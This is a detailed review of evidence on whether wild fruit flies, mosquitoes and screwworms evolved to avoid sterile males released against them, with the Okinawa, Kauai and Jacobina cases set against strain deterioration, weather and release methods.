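Selection that strong is possible, but six decades of separation would be an equally good explanation. Kasuya said that the results "seem to support" Hibino and Iwahashi's hypothesis, but conceded that they did not rule out random drift, a population bottleneck or selection by something other than the releases.

### One pair of islands

Hibino and Iwahashi compared one population that had received sterile males with one that had not. Testing more females would give a better estimate of the difference between the two islands, but would not show whether the releases caused it. If the populations had drifted apart in mate preference for some unrelated reason, there would be an even chance that the choosier one was the one that received sterile males. The same result across five or six pairs of islands would be hard to attribute to chance.

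Kasuya considered it highly likely that the melon fly went through a bottleneck when it arrived on Kume, where a few founders may have started the population that later spread to Okinawa. The Secretariat's review reports that trap catches in southern Okinawa then rose from 2.3 flies a day per thousand traps in late 1972 to 14,505 by the following October. Any inherited trait that happened to be common among the first arrivals, including a tendency to reject unfamiliar courtship, could have become common across the island within a year. Drift would have been too slow to change much once there were millions of flies.

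The programme also used poisoned cue-lure on Okinawa, which cut the number of wild males in the first area to about a twentieth before the releases began. Ishigaki's flies had no such treatment until October 1989. The survivors on Okinawa may have been males that responded weakly to the lure, and their daughters could have differed in other ways. This seems a minor worry, because laboratory attempts to breed melon flies with a weaker response to cue-lure reduced it only slightly, and even a twentieth of Okinawa's males was a very large number.

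The first factory was on Ishigaki, but its flies were irradiated in Naha, so any that escaped on Ishigaki would have been fertile. They could have bred with the island's wild flies and left descendants that were more receptive to factory males, which would make Okinawa's females look choosy by comparison. However, the later factory in Naha posed the same risk on Okinawa, where interbreeding would have hidden avoidance instead of mimicking it.

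### The missing measurement before the releases

A test of Okinawa's females from before November 1986 would remove many of these doubts. The closest is a field-cage experiment by Koyama and colleagues, published in May 1986, in which wild and mass-reared flies mated at random on a tree. If the wild flies came from Okinawa Island, the result supports Hibino and Iwahashi's view that females there accepted mass-reared males before the releases and refused them afterwards. If they came from elsewhere, the experiment shows only that some wild melon flies accepted mass-reared males, as Ishigaki's females apparently did.

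Random mating in the cage and Iwahashi's finding that courting factory males failed with wild females can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Koyama and colleagues counted which strains paired up, and factory males could have obtained their share of wild females by mounting them without courtship. Koyama and colleagues suggested that the strains mixed because both used the tree's leaves as a meeting place. The same males might do worse in open country, where a female can fly off to another lek.

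Negative results from cage tests may be unreliable. According to the Secretariat's review, the competitiveness of sterile melon flies in the field fell from about 0.8 when the factory strain was five to ten generations old to about 0.2 by the eighteenth generation. Laboratory tests did not detect this drop. The same caution applies to *Can the Okinawa mass-reared strain of the melon fly, Bactrocera cucurbitae* (Matsuyama and Kuba, 2004), whose tests in plastic cages found no tendency for factory flies and wild Taiwanese flies to mate with their own kind.

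Mass-reared flies also start mating earlier in the evening than wild ones, and the review mentions researchers' concern that breeding for fast development could separate the two strains' mating times enough to isolate them. A wild female that becomes receptive late in the evening would miss many sterile males without having to recognise them. Releases could select for such females, and a test that confined flies together all night would not reveal this selection.

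### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about females that researchers could, in principle, have tested with the same kind of factory-reared male.

| Explanation | Okinawa females before the releases | Laboratory-reared descendants of Okinawa females | Ishigaki females after releases began there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural resistance | As willing as Ishigaki females | Still less willing | Become less willing over generations |
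| Founder effects or drift | Already less willing | Still less willing | Stay as they were |
| Age, crowding or experience in the field | Depends on conditions at the time | As willing as Ishigaki females | Change when conditions change |
| Strain deterioration alone | As willing as Ishigaki females | As willing as Ishigaki females | As willing as Okinawa females |

Strain deterioration fits the results worst, because it predicts no difference between islands when the males are the same. Rearing both groups in the laboratory would have controlled for age and experience. Kasuya did this for the crosses and body measurements, but does not say in summarising the 1991 tests whether Hibino and Iwahashi did so for the females whose preferences they compared.

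Field conditions could well have mattered. The Secretariat's review reports that the age mix of wild melon flies varied with the season and the vegetation, and older females are more tolerant of males that mount without courting. Crowding also affects courtship. In a joint project in 1990 and 1991, Ito, Yamagishi and colleagues found that males on Okinawa waited for females in leks when flies were plentiful but flew about looking for them when flies were scarce. Males in Hawaii, where the population was sparser, also searched for females. The researchers considered this a flexible response to density that did not require a genetic difference between the two places. Females may be similarly flexible, and those on Okinawa in the late 1980s lived among enormous numbers of released males.

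If the females grew up in the laboratory, the main alternative explanation to behavioural resistance is an inherited difference that existed before the releases. Rearing females in the laboratory does not help distinguish between them, because both predict that daughters will resemble their mothers. There is also no known estimate of how heritable the females' response to sterile males was. The 1991 project measured the heritability of body size only. The Secretariat's review mentions experiments with eye-colour mutants on the genetics of mating behaviour, but gives no heritability for wild females' avoidance of sterile males.

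For a short time, researchers could have used the flies on Ishigaki to distinguish selection from an older difference. Releases began there in January 1990, and traps caught the last wild flies in most of the Yaeyama group in September 1991. Researchers could have compared females collected on Ishigaki towards the end of that period with the earlier ones. If the later females had also become choosy, Hibino and Iwahashi would have had a second population changing in the predicted direction, this time with a measurement from before the releases. Neither Kasuya nor the Secretariat's review mentions such a test. Both wild populations were gone by the end of 1993, so no more females can be collected from them.

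### What scientists in the programme concluded

Some of the programme's own scientists accepted that resistance had evolved. The Secretariat's review summarises a 1995 article by Ito, which its bibliography lists as written with Kakinohana, on why the eradication had succeeded. The article gives four technical reasons:

- a method of mass rearing that preserved the genes flies need in the wild;
- release numbers calculated from estimates of competitiveness;
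- extra releases in response to the evolution of resistance to sterile males;
- concentrated releases at hot spots.

The article lists the response to resistance separately from the response to hot spots. This is stronger evidence than anything David and colleagues cited for their claim that the programme changed its release numbers to counter resistance. It is also hard to reconcile with Kakinohana's accounts of 1993 and 1997, which attribute the extra releases on Okinawa to hot spots and do not mention resistance. The managers may have had both in mind, or the article may reflect a later interpretation of decisions made for other reasons. In either case, it makes deliberate action against resistance more plausible than the operational reports suggest.

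The review gives two likely reasons for the fall in competitiveness, resistance and changes in the factory flies' own mating behaviour, but does not estimate how much each contributed. Males from the 36th and 37th factory generations competed no worse than those from the 17th and 18th, as would be expected if the strain had largely finished adapting to the factory. Using models that allowed for these changes, researchers judged that female choice had a fairly small effect and that the programme could make up for the lost competitiveness by releasing more flies.

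## Mediterranean fruit flies on Kauai, the second reported case

The second report came from the Hawaiian island of Kauai, where US Department of Agriculture researchers released sterile Mediterranean fruit flies (*Ceratitis capitata*), or medflies, over coffee fields. They were testing whether releasing only males would work better than releasing both sexes. Sterile females cost money to rear and do little to reduce the wild population, and sterile males may waste time mating with them. The trials went very well at first, but by September 1993 they were going so badly that the researchers stopped releasing flies, as McInnis, Tam and colleagues report in *Field Evaluations of a Genetic Sexing Strain of Ceratitis capitata in Hawaii*.

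### The males-only trials

The researchers used a strain with brown male pupae and white female pupae, so a machine could separate the sexes by colour. In the first trial, they put out pupae every week in several coffee fields. Some fields received about 60,000 flies of both sexes, and others received about 30,000 flies, nearly all of one sex, so the mixed and males-only fields received similar numbers of males.

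McInnis and colleagues measured egg sterility, the share of eggs in the coffee berries that failed to hatch, after subtracting the natural failure rate in an untreated field. In the fields that received both sexes, sterility rose to about 45% and then fell. In the males-only field, it reached 40–50%, then climbed quickly to 100% and stayed there for several weeks, until the trial ended. If many females in that field had been avoiding sterile males, some of their eggs should have hatched. The team estimated the competitiveness of the males-only flies at 0.62 or 1.33, depending on the formula, compared with 0.14 for the standard factory strain, which was released as a mixture of both sexes.

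A larger comparison began in May 1992, with aircraft dropping flies over two plots of one square mile each. The plot for the males-only strain had received almost no sterile flies before, while the plot for the standard strain lay inside an area where aircraft had been dropping that strain for two years. Each plot received about a million males, and the standard plot also received a similar number of females.

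Besides checking eggs, the researchers dissected wild females caught in traps. Irradiated sperm have shorter heads than normal sperm, so measuring about ten sperm from a female usually showed which kind of male she had mated with.

The last column of the table applies the formula given earlier, and attributes all the missing sterility to low competitiveness, whatever the real cause.

| Trial | Sterile flies | Earlier releases there | Release ratio | Egg sterility | Implied competitiveness |
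|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New plot, to September 1992 | Males only | Almost none | About 20:1 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Old release area, 1992 | Standard strain, both sexes | Two years | 50–100:1 | 10–20% | 0.001–0.005 |
| Old release area, 1993 | Each strain in its own plot | About three years | 100:1 or more | 10–30% | 0.004 or less |

In 1992, a sterile male in the old release area was about a twentieth to a hundredth as effective as one in the new plot. But the plots differed in strain and sex ratio as well as in their history of releases. In the first trial, males-only releases were about four times as effective per fly as mixed ones. The differences in strain and sex ratio could explain part of the gap, though probably not all of it.

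The 1993 trial is a better comparison because it used the males-only strain in the old release area. If males of that strain had competed as well as they did in the new plot a year earlier, a ratio of 100:1 would have made about 92% of eggs sterile. The males-only plot did consistently better than the standard one, but egg sterility there never exceeded 30%.

The two results are a year apart, and by the second, crews had switched to releasing adult flies from vehicles. Estimates of competitiveness also vary considerably for other reasons. The competitiveness of the males-only strain had already fallen at least fivefold between the first trial and the new plot of 1992, before the researchers suspected resistance in either place. The further drop in 1993 was more than 25-fold, which is harder to attribute to ordinary variation, but the comparison is based on only one plot in each year.

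### Hurricane Iniki

Hurricane Iniki struck Kauai on 11 September 1992, days after sterility in the new plot reached 70%. The damage stopped all trapping and egg sampling for two months. When the researchers returned, the wild population was recovering rapidly, probably because pupae had survived underground. Sterility in the new plot never reached 50% again, and was around 25% for most of the time until the aerial releases ended in May 1993.

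McInnis and colleagues thought the storm might have selected certain flies, or that the timing might have been a coincidence. A simpler possibility is that there were more wild flies. They report the 20:1 ratio for a period when wild flies were scarce, and give no ratio for the months after the storm. If competitiveness stayed at 0.12, sterility would fall from 70% to 25% when the ratio dropped to about 3:1. A sevenfold rise in wild flies relative to sterile ones would produce that ratio without any change in the females.

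Flies could also have moved in from the old release area, bringing any resistance that had evolved there. Selection within the new plot is a less likely explanation, because releases had run for only four months, or a few medfly generations, when the storm hit. The fall in sterility in the new plot is therefore weak evidence for resistance.

Sterility in the old release area had already been low, at 10–20%, for about a year before Iniki, so the storm cannot have caused it. McInnis and colleagues concluded that resistance had become established there around 1991, in places that had received sterile flies continuously for several years.

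### What the cage tests add

During the aerial releases, the researchers also put factory flies and wild flies together in outdoor cages. The wild flies came from Kauai and from coffee-growing areas on Maui and the island of Hawaii, where there had been no sterile releases. Over 1992 and into 1993, factory males increasingly failed to mate with Kauai females, but their success with females from the other islands did not decline in the same way.

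If strain deterioration were the only cause, the males would have mated less often with females from all three islands. The coffee itself also seems an unlikely cause, because the site on the island of Hawaii grew the same varieties as Kauai.

In the same cages, factory females mated with wild Kauai males at normal rates. The Kauai males were therefore healthy enough to mate, and the two kinds of fly were still active at the same time of day. These matings are weaker evidence that the Kauai females had become choosy, because factory females generally accept wild males about as readily as sterile ones.

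The Kauai evidence is better than the Okinawa comparison in one respect. Hibino and Iwahashi found a difference between two islands, but it could have existed before the releases began. On Kauai, the researchers saw females' behaviour change during the releases while females elsewhere stayed much the same, which an earlier difference between the islands would not explain.

The hurricane might have caused the decline, since it devastated the island where the sterile males had been released. If only a few flies had survived, their descendants could have differed from the earlier population by chance. But the population's quick recovery suggests that many survived, and whether a female survived underground as a pupa should have little to do with which males she accepts as an adult. Mating counts from before and after September 1992 would help to settle this, but McInnis and colleagues describe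 the decline without giving any.

They also do not describe rearing females from the different islands under the same conditions before testing them, so the refusal could reflect the females' age or experience in the field. McInnis, Lance and Jackson made the case for resistance in a separate 1996 paper, *Behavioral resistence to the sterile insect technique by Mediterranean fruit fly (Diptera: Tephritidae) in Hawaii*, which later reviews cite.

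### Reluctant females in other places

Wild medfly females are reluctant to mate with factory males even where nobody has reported resistance. Lance, McInnis and colleagues (2000), in *Courtship Among Sterile and Wild Ceratitis capitata*, watched three wild strains and three factory strains on caged trees in Hawaii and Guatemala. Wild females mated in 28% of 199 encounters with wild males but in 8% of 261 encounters with sterile males. Sterile females accepted sterile males in 24% of encounters and wild males in 26%.

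The sterile males attracted females into their territories and began courting about as well as wild males did. Wild females rejected them later, during the courtship display, after the male had mounted, or at both points, depending on the strains. McInnis and Lance, two of the researchers who had reported resistance on Kauai, found that wild females were less willing to accept sterile males in Guatemala as well as in Hawaii.

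Shelly (2001), in *Outcrossing and the Mating Competitiveness of Male Mediterranean Fruit Flies*, found a similar result with wild females from Hawaii Volcanoes National Park, on the island of Hawaii. In field cages with equal numbers of each kind of male, males from Hawaii's standard factory strain, kept in captivity since 1956, accounted for 32% of 597 matings. These males had not been irradiated, so radiation does not explain their poor performance. Shelly noted that the strain had competed equally with wild males in tests published in 1983, and concluded that most of its decline had happened within the previous 15 years, a period that includes the Kauai trials.

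A female refusing a sterile male therefore doesn't by itself show that her population has evolved. The evidence from Kauai has to be a change in refusal rates over time, or a difference in refusal rates between Kauai females and females whose ancestors never encountered sterile males. The cage tests provided both kinds of evidence, but the field results mostly did not.

Females' ordinary reluctance to mate with sterile males does not explain the field results either. If females accepted sterile males 8% of the time and wild males 28% of the time, a sterile male would mate about 0.29 times as often as a wild one, assuming both met females equally often. At a release ratio of 100:1, sterile males would still sterilise about 97% of eggs. The figure on Kauai was 10–30%, so either the females there were far choosier or many sterile males failed before a female could assess them, for example because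 they died early or stayed near the release site. Traps may also have caught sterile males more readily than wild ones, which would exaggerate the ratio.

Later trials in Guatemalan coffee plots show how badly releases can go for other reasons. Rendón, McInnis and colleagues found that a strain released as both sexes produced only 12% sterility at ratios above 1,000:1, worse than anything reported from Kauai. In the same trial, a males-only strain produced more than 70% sterility in a year when release ratios reached 100:1. The standard strain's poor result on Kauai therefore needs no special explanation. The males-only strain's poor result there in 1993 is more surprising, because the Guatemalan males-only strain did well at a similar ratio, although the two strains were different.

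Shelly and McInnis (2015), in *Sterile Insect Technique and Control of Tephritid Fruit Flies*, report that medfly programmes reached about 80% egg sterility only at release ratios above 300:1, while melon fly programmes did so at ratios below 50:1. They suggest that medfly courtship is more elaborate, so factory rearing can impair more of it, but they admit that the data are scant. By the same formula as before, a strain that needed 300:1 to reach 80% would give about 57% at 100:1, so the 1993 results were poor even for medflies.

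The low sterility on Kauai is another problem for the resistance explanation. When only 10–20% of eggs are sterile, a female who never mates with a sterile male leaves just 11–25% more offspring than the average female. Her advantage would be much larger if sterile males got most of the matings. For strong resistance to evolve within a few years, the releases probably had to work fairly well at first. McInnis and colleagues do not report sterility in the old release area during its first year, so it is unclear whether the releases did work well then.

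Factory flies may have done better in Hawaii in earlier years. Harris, Cunningham and colleagues (1986) report in *Development of the Sterile-Insect Technique on the Island of Lanai, Hawaii* that a pilot programme with the laboratory strain held Lanai's wild population 99% below its earlier level for six months. But that success came before most of the deterioration that Shelly describes, so we can't tell from it how well the same strain did on Kauai around 1990.

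The cage tests make evolved avoidance on Kauai plausible, and probably more likely than not. It is much less clear how much of the failure in the field this avoidance caused. The factory males were already mating poorly with wild females elsewhere, and even modest resistance would have lowered their success further.

### The search for males that Kauai females would accept

After ending the releases, McInnis and colleagues collected several wild populations from the resistant area and began rearing them, hoping that one would provide males that resistant females would accept. They also filmed courtship to find out how resistant and non-resistant flies differed. They aimed to return to Kauai and finish testing the males-only strains.

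Bull and Gomulkiewicz explain why evolved avoidance might be harder to fix than a deteriorated strain. Fresh wild stock can restore the mating ability of factory males, but it does not reverse evolution in the wild females. A new strain would have to lack whatever trait the females had evolved to reject. If that trait were a behaviour that males acquire in the factory, fresh stock would work at first but could fail again as it adapted to captivity.

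The search could also have tested whether the females had evolved resistance or the factory males had deteriorated. Both explanations predict that Kauai females would prefer newly collected males to the old factory males. To distinguish between them, the researchers would have needed to offer both kinds of male to females from Kauai and from an island without releases. If the Kauai females had evolved resistance, the new males' advantage over the old ones would be larger with them than with the other females.

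This work does not appear to have produced a strain that solved the problem on Kauai. Later research in Hawaii tried to improve factory males in general. McInnis, Shelly and Komatsu (2002), in *Improving male mating competitiveness and survival in the field for medfly*, bred from factory males that had mated with wild females in field cages, and repeated the selection for four more cycles. This made the males about three times as competitive as unselected ones, or 2.5 times after irradiation. Exposing the selected males to ginger root oil before the test improved them further. The summary of their results does not mention Kauai's resistant females.

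Researchers did not abandon the idea of releasing only males. The USDA's Agricultural Research Service described six years of tests of a males-only strain in the coffee plantations of southwestern Guatemala.

### Other reports from the field

As of 2026, Okinawa and Kauai appear to be the only places where researchers have used mating tests to argue that wild females evolved to avoid sterile males. *The impact of female mating strategies on the success of insect control* (Sutter, Price and Wedell, 2021) cites only these two field cases and describes such avoidance as apparently "quite rare". But few programmes test their wild females' preferences over time, so some cases could have gone unnoticed.

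Sutter and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Kuriwada and colleagues in which the solanaceous fruit fly, a relative of the melon fly, evolved alongside sterilised males. The females became no more likely to discriminate against those males or to mate repeatedly. Sutter and colleagues caution that the starting population may have lacked the inherited variation in repeated mating that selection would need. Variation in discrimination could also have been missing, particularly in a small laboratory population.

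A possible third field case comes from Jacobina, a Brazilian city of about 75,000 people. From June 2013 to September 2015, workers released about 450,000 male *Aedes aegypti* mosquitoes a week to reduce the local population of the species, which spreads dengue and other diseases. The males came from OX513A, a strain the company Oxitec engineered to carry a gene that kills most of its offspring. The releases greatly reduced the wild population, but after about 18 months it rebounded almost to its original level while releases continued.

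Evans, Kotsakiozi and colleagues (2019), in *Transgenic Aedes aegypti Mosquitoes Transfer Genes into a Natural Population*, mention speculation that wild females had begun to discriminate against the released males, but did not test it. They rely on field data from Garziera and colleagues' *Effect of interruption of over-flooding releases of transgenic mosquitoes over wild population* for the rebound. For discrimination they cite Powell (2018), who argues in *Genetic Variation in Insect Vectors* that the great genetic variety of wild mosquitoes can cause sterile-male programmes to fail. Powell also co-wrote the Jacobina paper.

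The genetic results from Jacobina are consistent with avoidance, but also with other explanations. In the three neighbourhoods with releases, 45–60% of the wild-type mosquitoes sampled after 12 months carried detectable ancestry from the released strain, compared with only about 19–24% in the final samples, taken after 27 to 30 months. This drop would be expected if females had stopped mating with the released males, but also if the released males had become weaker or, as Evans and colleagues suggest, if mosquitoes of mixed ancestry survived poorly. The final samples contained only 21 to 26 mosquitoes per neighbourhood, and some came from after the releases had ended.

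Resistance to the inserted gene, which was the same in every OX513A male, could also have caused a rebound.

The journal, Scientific Reports, later published an *Editorial Expression of Concern* (2020) that criticised the paper's title, some of its language and its claim that interbreeding had made the local mosquitoes more robust. Some of the authors told the editors that they had not approved the final version. Six of the ten authors agreed with the expression of concern and four, including Evans and Powell, disagreed.

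The editors neither endorsed nor rejected the suggestion about mating, which was not among the points they listed, and it remains an untested explanation for the rebound. Researchers could have tested it during the releases by offering OX513A males to two groups of females, one raised from eggs collected in the treated neighbourhoods and the other from eggs collected in the city centre, about four kilometres away, where no OX513A males had been released. Mosquitoes may have moved between the two areas, which would have made any difference between the groups harder to detect.

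## Failures caused by the released males, from screwworms to fruit flies

Release programmes can also fail without any change in the wild females. A colony that breeds in a factory for years adapts to the factory, and its males may fly, court or survive poorly outside. This is called strain deterioration, and it lowers the competitiveness, c, in the formula P = M / (M + cS). Too much radiation or rough handling also lowers c. Males dropped in the wrong places may never meet a wild female, which has the same effect as releasing fewer of them. The American screwworm programme seemed nearly complete by 1970 but ran into serious trouble soon afterwards, and entomologists have disagreed about which of these problems, if any, caused it.

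### The Texas outbreak of 1972

*Screwworm control and eradication in the southern United States of America* (Novy 1991) gives the number of infested animals reported each year in the southwestern states and the average output of the programme's factory near Mission, Texas.

| Year | Reported cases | Sterile flies per week from Mission |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 153 | 133 million |
| 1971 | 473 | 135 million |
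| 1972 | 95,626 | 172 million |
| 1973 | 15,016 | 212 million |
| 1974 | 7,273 | 205 million |
| 1975 | 17,568 | 162 million |
| 1976 | 29,671 | 165 million |
| 1977 | 468 | 214 million |
| 1978 | 7,230 | 205 million |
| 1979 | 90 | 116 million |

Texas had 90,980 of the 1972 cases. The factory reached its maximum output that May, but by then screwworms had spread across the whole state.

Bush, Neck and Kitto (1976), in *Screwworm Eradication*, argued that the factory had unintentionally selected for flies that could not compete in the wild. They pointed to a variant of an enzyme that helps power the flight muscles. The variant was rare in wild flies but had become common in factory flies, and they suspected that males carrying it performed poorly in the field.

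The enzyme was good evidence that the factory flies had changed, but not that they were winning fewer matings. Gutierrez, Ponti and Arias (2019), in *Deconstructing the eradication of new world screwworm in North America*, quote Thomas's 1993 statement that evidence of impaired competitiveness in the field was still lacking. The speed of the outbreak also fits this explanation poorly. Cases rose about 200-fold in a single year, whereas a strain that adapts gradually should fail gradually, unless weather unfavourable to the wild flies had been masking its weakness.

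In 1982, Richardson and colleagues raised another possibility, that wild screwworms belonged to several populations that did not interbreed. Some females would then have refused the factory's males from the start, which would look like behavioural resistance even though nothing had evolved in response to the releases. But LaChance and colleagues found similar gene frequencies in widely separated populations and no sign of mating incompatibility between them.

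A trial in Puerto Rico is also evidence against a mismatch between factory and local flies. From 1971 to 1975 the programme released sterile flies there from Texan stock and from flies collected on the island, and Novy reports that the two worked equally well. Both stocks were reared in captivity, so the comparison tests the effect of the flies' origin better than the effect of factory rearing.

### Weather, ticks and the way the flies were dropped

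Much of the outbreak's timing fits the weather. Three tropical storms brought heavy rain to the Gulf Coast in late 1971, and a warm winter followed. Gutierrez and colleagues related the number of cases in a year, C(y), to two measurements from the year before. R is monsoon rainfall in northwestern Mexico in millimetres, and K adds up the daily death rates that cool weather would cause among screwworms at McAllen, on the Texan border:

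log₁₀ C(y) = 6.568 + 0.028 R(y − 1) − 0.602 K(y − 1).

With 1971's values of about 80 for R and 6.67 for K, the equation gives about 62,000 cases in 1972. With 1976's K of 10.3, and assuming average rainfall for the period, it gives about 300 cases in 1977. Weather alone could therefore account for both the outbreak and the recovery, with no change in the strain or the females.

However, Gutierrez and colleagues fitted the equation to those same years, so the close agreement is weaker evidence than a correct forecast would be. It also doesn't rule out a weak strain, which would have left the programme with a smaller margin in a bad year.

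Novy notes that ranchers had also cut back on the labour and horses they used to inspect their herds, and that southern Texas had 44% more cattle in 1972 than in 1959. Between 1972 and 1976, an ear tick spread and caused record numbers of wounds where screwworms could lay eggs.

From the end of 1966, the programme also saved on flights by packing 2,000 flies into each box instead of 400 and spacing flight lines about 16 kilometres apart. Crews narrowed the gap to 8 kilometres during the 1972 outbreak, but this still left the flies in widely spaced clumps.

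A 1976 trial in South Texas suggests that spreading sterile screwworms more evenly helped them mate with wild flies. According to *Responses of the Screwworm, Cochliomyia Hominivorax, to Two Sterile Male Release Methods*, one area received 477–681 flies per square kilometre each week, dropped in units of 400 along lines 2 kilometres apart. The rest of South Texas received 858–2,574, in units of 2,000 along lines 8 kilometres apart. Sterile matings were more frequent in the first area, although it received fewer flies. The density of egg masses was about the same in both, so the more even spread did not measurably reduce the wild population during the trial.

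Estimating competitiveness from the number of flies released would have given a much lower figure for the second area. If both areas received the same stock, as seems likely, the difference came from the flight plan. Gutierrez and colleagues think that inefficient release hindered the screwworm programme much more than poor competitiveness did.

Novy doesn't mention new stock in describing the programme's recovery, but describes several other changes within a few months. A second factory opened in Mexico in August 1976 and was producing 200 million flies a week by December. Mission increased its output to about the same level, and crews in the United States went back to boxes of 400 and lines 3.2 kilometres apart. The weather had also become less favourable to the screwworm. Even if the new factory started with a fresh colony, the recovery is poor evidence that the old strain had been the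 problem, because so much else changed at the same time.

### Panama's barrier and the present outbreak

By 2006 the screwworm was gone from all of Panama except Darién, the province next to Colombia. A factory in Panama supplied tens of millions of sterile flies a week to keep the species from returning. This barrier of sterile flies failed around 2022. APHIS's *New World Screwworm Outbreak in Central America and Mexico*, a summary by the USDA's animal and plant health agency, puts Panama's cases at more than 6,500 in 2023, compared with about 25 in an average year. Screwworms reached Mexico by November 2024 and Texas in June 2026.

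Strain deterioration is again a leading suspected cause. By 2022, the factory had been using the same strain for 16 years, according to FactCheck.org's article *Democrats’ and Republicans’ Screwworm Blame Spin* (2026). Entomologists told the site that the factory should have replaced its strain at least every eight years, or even every two or three. David Taylor, a retired USDA entomologist, thought deterioration was very possibly to blame but called this only a suspicion. Paul Kaiser, a geneticist who had helped lead two screwworm factories, was more certain that the males could not compete.

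Taylor also said that the factory checked the flies' basic functions but had no direct test of how well they worked in the field. Most of the evidence against the strain is therefore its age. Panama's director of the programme at the time agreed that the flies had not been effective enough, but also blamed a larger cattle population in Darién, inattentive ranchers and climate change. Another entomologist, Maxwell Scott, pointed to a rise in cases on the Colombian side of the border.

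Radiation may have weakened the males as well. Sterilising female screwworms takes about twice the dose that males need, and the factories have been irradiating both together. USDA researcher Alex Arp explains in Oklahoma Farm Report's *USDA Researchers Advance Sterile Insect Technique with Male-Only “NovoFly” Strain* that the higher dose somewhat reduces the males' health and their ability to mate. A males-only strain would allow a lower dose. But the problem would affect a fresh colony as much as an old one, so it cannot explain why a barrier that had held for years broke down when it did.

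As of December 2026, nobody appears to have reported mating avoidance in this outbreak. In an interview with Yates (2026), *What have decades of eradication efforts taught us*, the entomologist May Berenbaum warns that continuous use of a control method that kills much of a pest population is an excellent way to select for resistance, but she describes no case in the screwworm. Wild females at Panama's barrier encountered sterile males for many years, but wild flies kept arriving from Colombia. Most of the arriving flies' ancestors had probably never met a sterile male, so the new flies would have diluted any resistance.

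The programme eventually changed its stock, bringing a frozen strain into production by March 2023 and establishing another in 2024 from 11 lines of flies collected in Panama and Costa Rica. The screwworm kept moving north, but this is weak evidence that the females were at fault, because even excellent males would have struggled in such small numbers. The United States' agriculture secretary estimated that the campaign needed 400–500 million flies a week, and the only factory could make about 100 million.

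KSL's *A billion flies are now in the screwworm fight* (2026) reports that cases in the United States then fell from 30 in June 2026 to 14 in July and 4 in August. A second factory had opened in Mexico in June. The fall would be surprising if wild females now generally refused factory males, but the numbers are small. Taylor had warned of unreported cases among livestock and wildlife, and recalled how few cases there were in 1971.

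### Crossing Hawaii's old strain with wild flies

Fruit flies provide more direct evidence of deterioration, because researchers have watched factory males compete for females. Hawaii's standard medfly strain did badly in the test described earlier, and Shelly summarises several previous attempts to find out why. Males of that strain found natural leks, displayed as often as wild males and fought just as well. They attracted females equally well from 5 to 10 metres away. But when a female came close, they were more likely than wild males to start vibrating their wings before she had responded, which made the courtship less likely to continue.

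Factory cages may favour short courtship. Calkins, cited by Shelly, suggested that in a dense crowd, other males are more likely to interrupt a male who courts for longer. Researchers later found shortened courtship in a factory strain in Costa Rica.

Shelly tested whether new genes could repair the damage. He mated factory females with wild males to start two hybrid lines, each from 250 pairs. For each mating trial, he released 100 males of the line being tested, 100 wild males and 100 wild females into a large cage around a guava tree, and observers collected mating pairs for four hours. The last column below divides the tested males' matings by those of the wild males. This ratio measures the tested males' competitiveness because equal numbers of both were released.

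| Males tested | Their matings | Wild males' matings | Competitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old factory strain | 190 | 407 | 0.47 |
| Line 1, first generation | 179 | 170 | 1.05 |
| Line 2, first generation | 153 | 142 | 1.08 |
| Line 1, tenth generation | 106 | 223 | 0.48 |
| Line 2, tenth generation | 154 | 204 | 0.75 |

A single cross made the males as successful as wild ones. Ten generations later, line 1 had lost all of the gain and line 2 roughly half. Shelly concluded that crossing would have to be frequent, perhaps annual, to be effective.

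In the tenth-generation test, the wild flies came from peaches on Maui instead of from Hawaii Volcanoes National Park, because a drought had made the original host fruit scarce. This weakens the test, since Maui females may have been more selective about mates and Shelly did not offer them first-generation hybrids for comparison. Both lines were tested with Maui females, though, so the wild flies' origin does not explain why line 2 did better than line 1.

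Founding a new strain from wild flies may not help for much longer than crossing the old strain with them. Shelly reports unpublished Mexican tests in which males from a completely new strain obtained 36% of matings when competing with wild males, and hybrids obtained 28%. Both strains had been mass-reared for only about a year. Males-only strains are even harder to refresh, because an ordinary cross breaks up the rearranged chromosomes that allow the factory to remove the females. Rebuilding the arrangement takes several generations of controlled mating.

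Colonies do not always deteriorate this fast. *Improvement of the Mass-Rearing Protocols for the South American Fruit Fly* describes a colony whose sterile males remained compatible with wild females after two years, or 24 generations, with no new wild flies added. The paper suggests that less crowded rearing may have helped, though the strain's ancestry could also have mattered.

### Okinawa's factory strain

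The melon fly programme replaced its first factory strain in 1978–79, before the large campaigns on Miyako and Okinawa. *Quality Problems in the Mass-Rearing for the Melon Fly, Dacus cucurbitae Coquillett* (Koyama, 1982) compares the old strain, the new one and wild flies. In tethered flight tests, fewer factory flies than wild flies flew for more than 100 minutes. The new strain, after about 15 generations, was hardly better than the old one after 51. It had matched the old strain's high egg production after about seven generations of selection. Koyama concluded that a strain's character seemed to become fixed early in mass rearing.

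The old strain also dispersed less well. In three experiments, traps recaptured factory males at only 27–60% of the rate for wild males. Half of the factory flies had mated before the wild flies started. Koyama thought managers could make up for weak flight by distributing the flies carefully, but saw the difference in mating time as a more serious obstacle.

Factory males did not have this disadvantage in small cages. They won more matings than wild males when each fly had little space, but their lead shrank as researchers increased the cage size from 1.4 to 5,832 litres. Koyama could not say whether factory males would have fallen behind in an even larger cage.

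Cages may also help explain why two studies of a later Okinawan strain, both using wild Taiwanese flies, seem to conflict. In the 2004 cage tests, Matsuyama and Kuba found that neither strain preferred its own kind. In 2009, they reported that factory males were less competitive in mate-choice tests, and called for improved males or a new foreign strain as an urgent precaution against another invasion.

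Both results could be correct, because the tests measured different things. If factory males won 40% of the matings with wild females and 40% of those with factory females, a test for whether each strain prefers its own kind would find no preference, but the factory males' competitiveness would be only 0.67. The earlier test may also have been too small to detect a modest difference. The strain is less likely to have deteriorated further between the studies, since both give its age as about 150 generations.

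In the 2009 study, factory males mated later in the day than Taiwanese flies, whereas Koyama had found factory flies mating earlier than Okinawan ones. The factory strain could have changed, or Taiwanese flies might naturally mate earlier. In either case, the females had not been exposed to Okinawa's releases, so their preference for wild males can be explained without evolved resistance.

### Species with elaborate courtship

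Lance and McInnis proposed in 2005 that factory rearing most harms species with elaborate courtship, and Shelly and McInnis tested this by comparing release ratios. They first calculated that egg sterility of about 80% would cut births enough to balance deaths in the melon fly, the oriental fruit fly and the medfly.

In the competitiveness formula, sterility reaches 80% when cS/M equals 4. The melon fly ratio given earlier, below 50:1, therefore implies a competitiveness above 0.08, and the medfly ratio, above 300:1, implies one below about 0.013.

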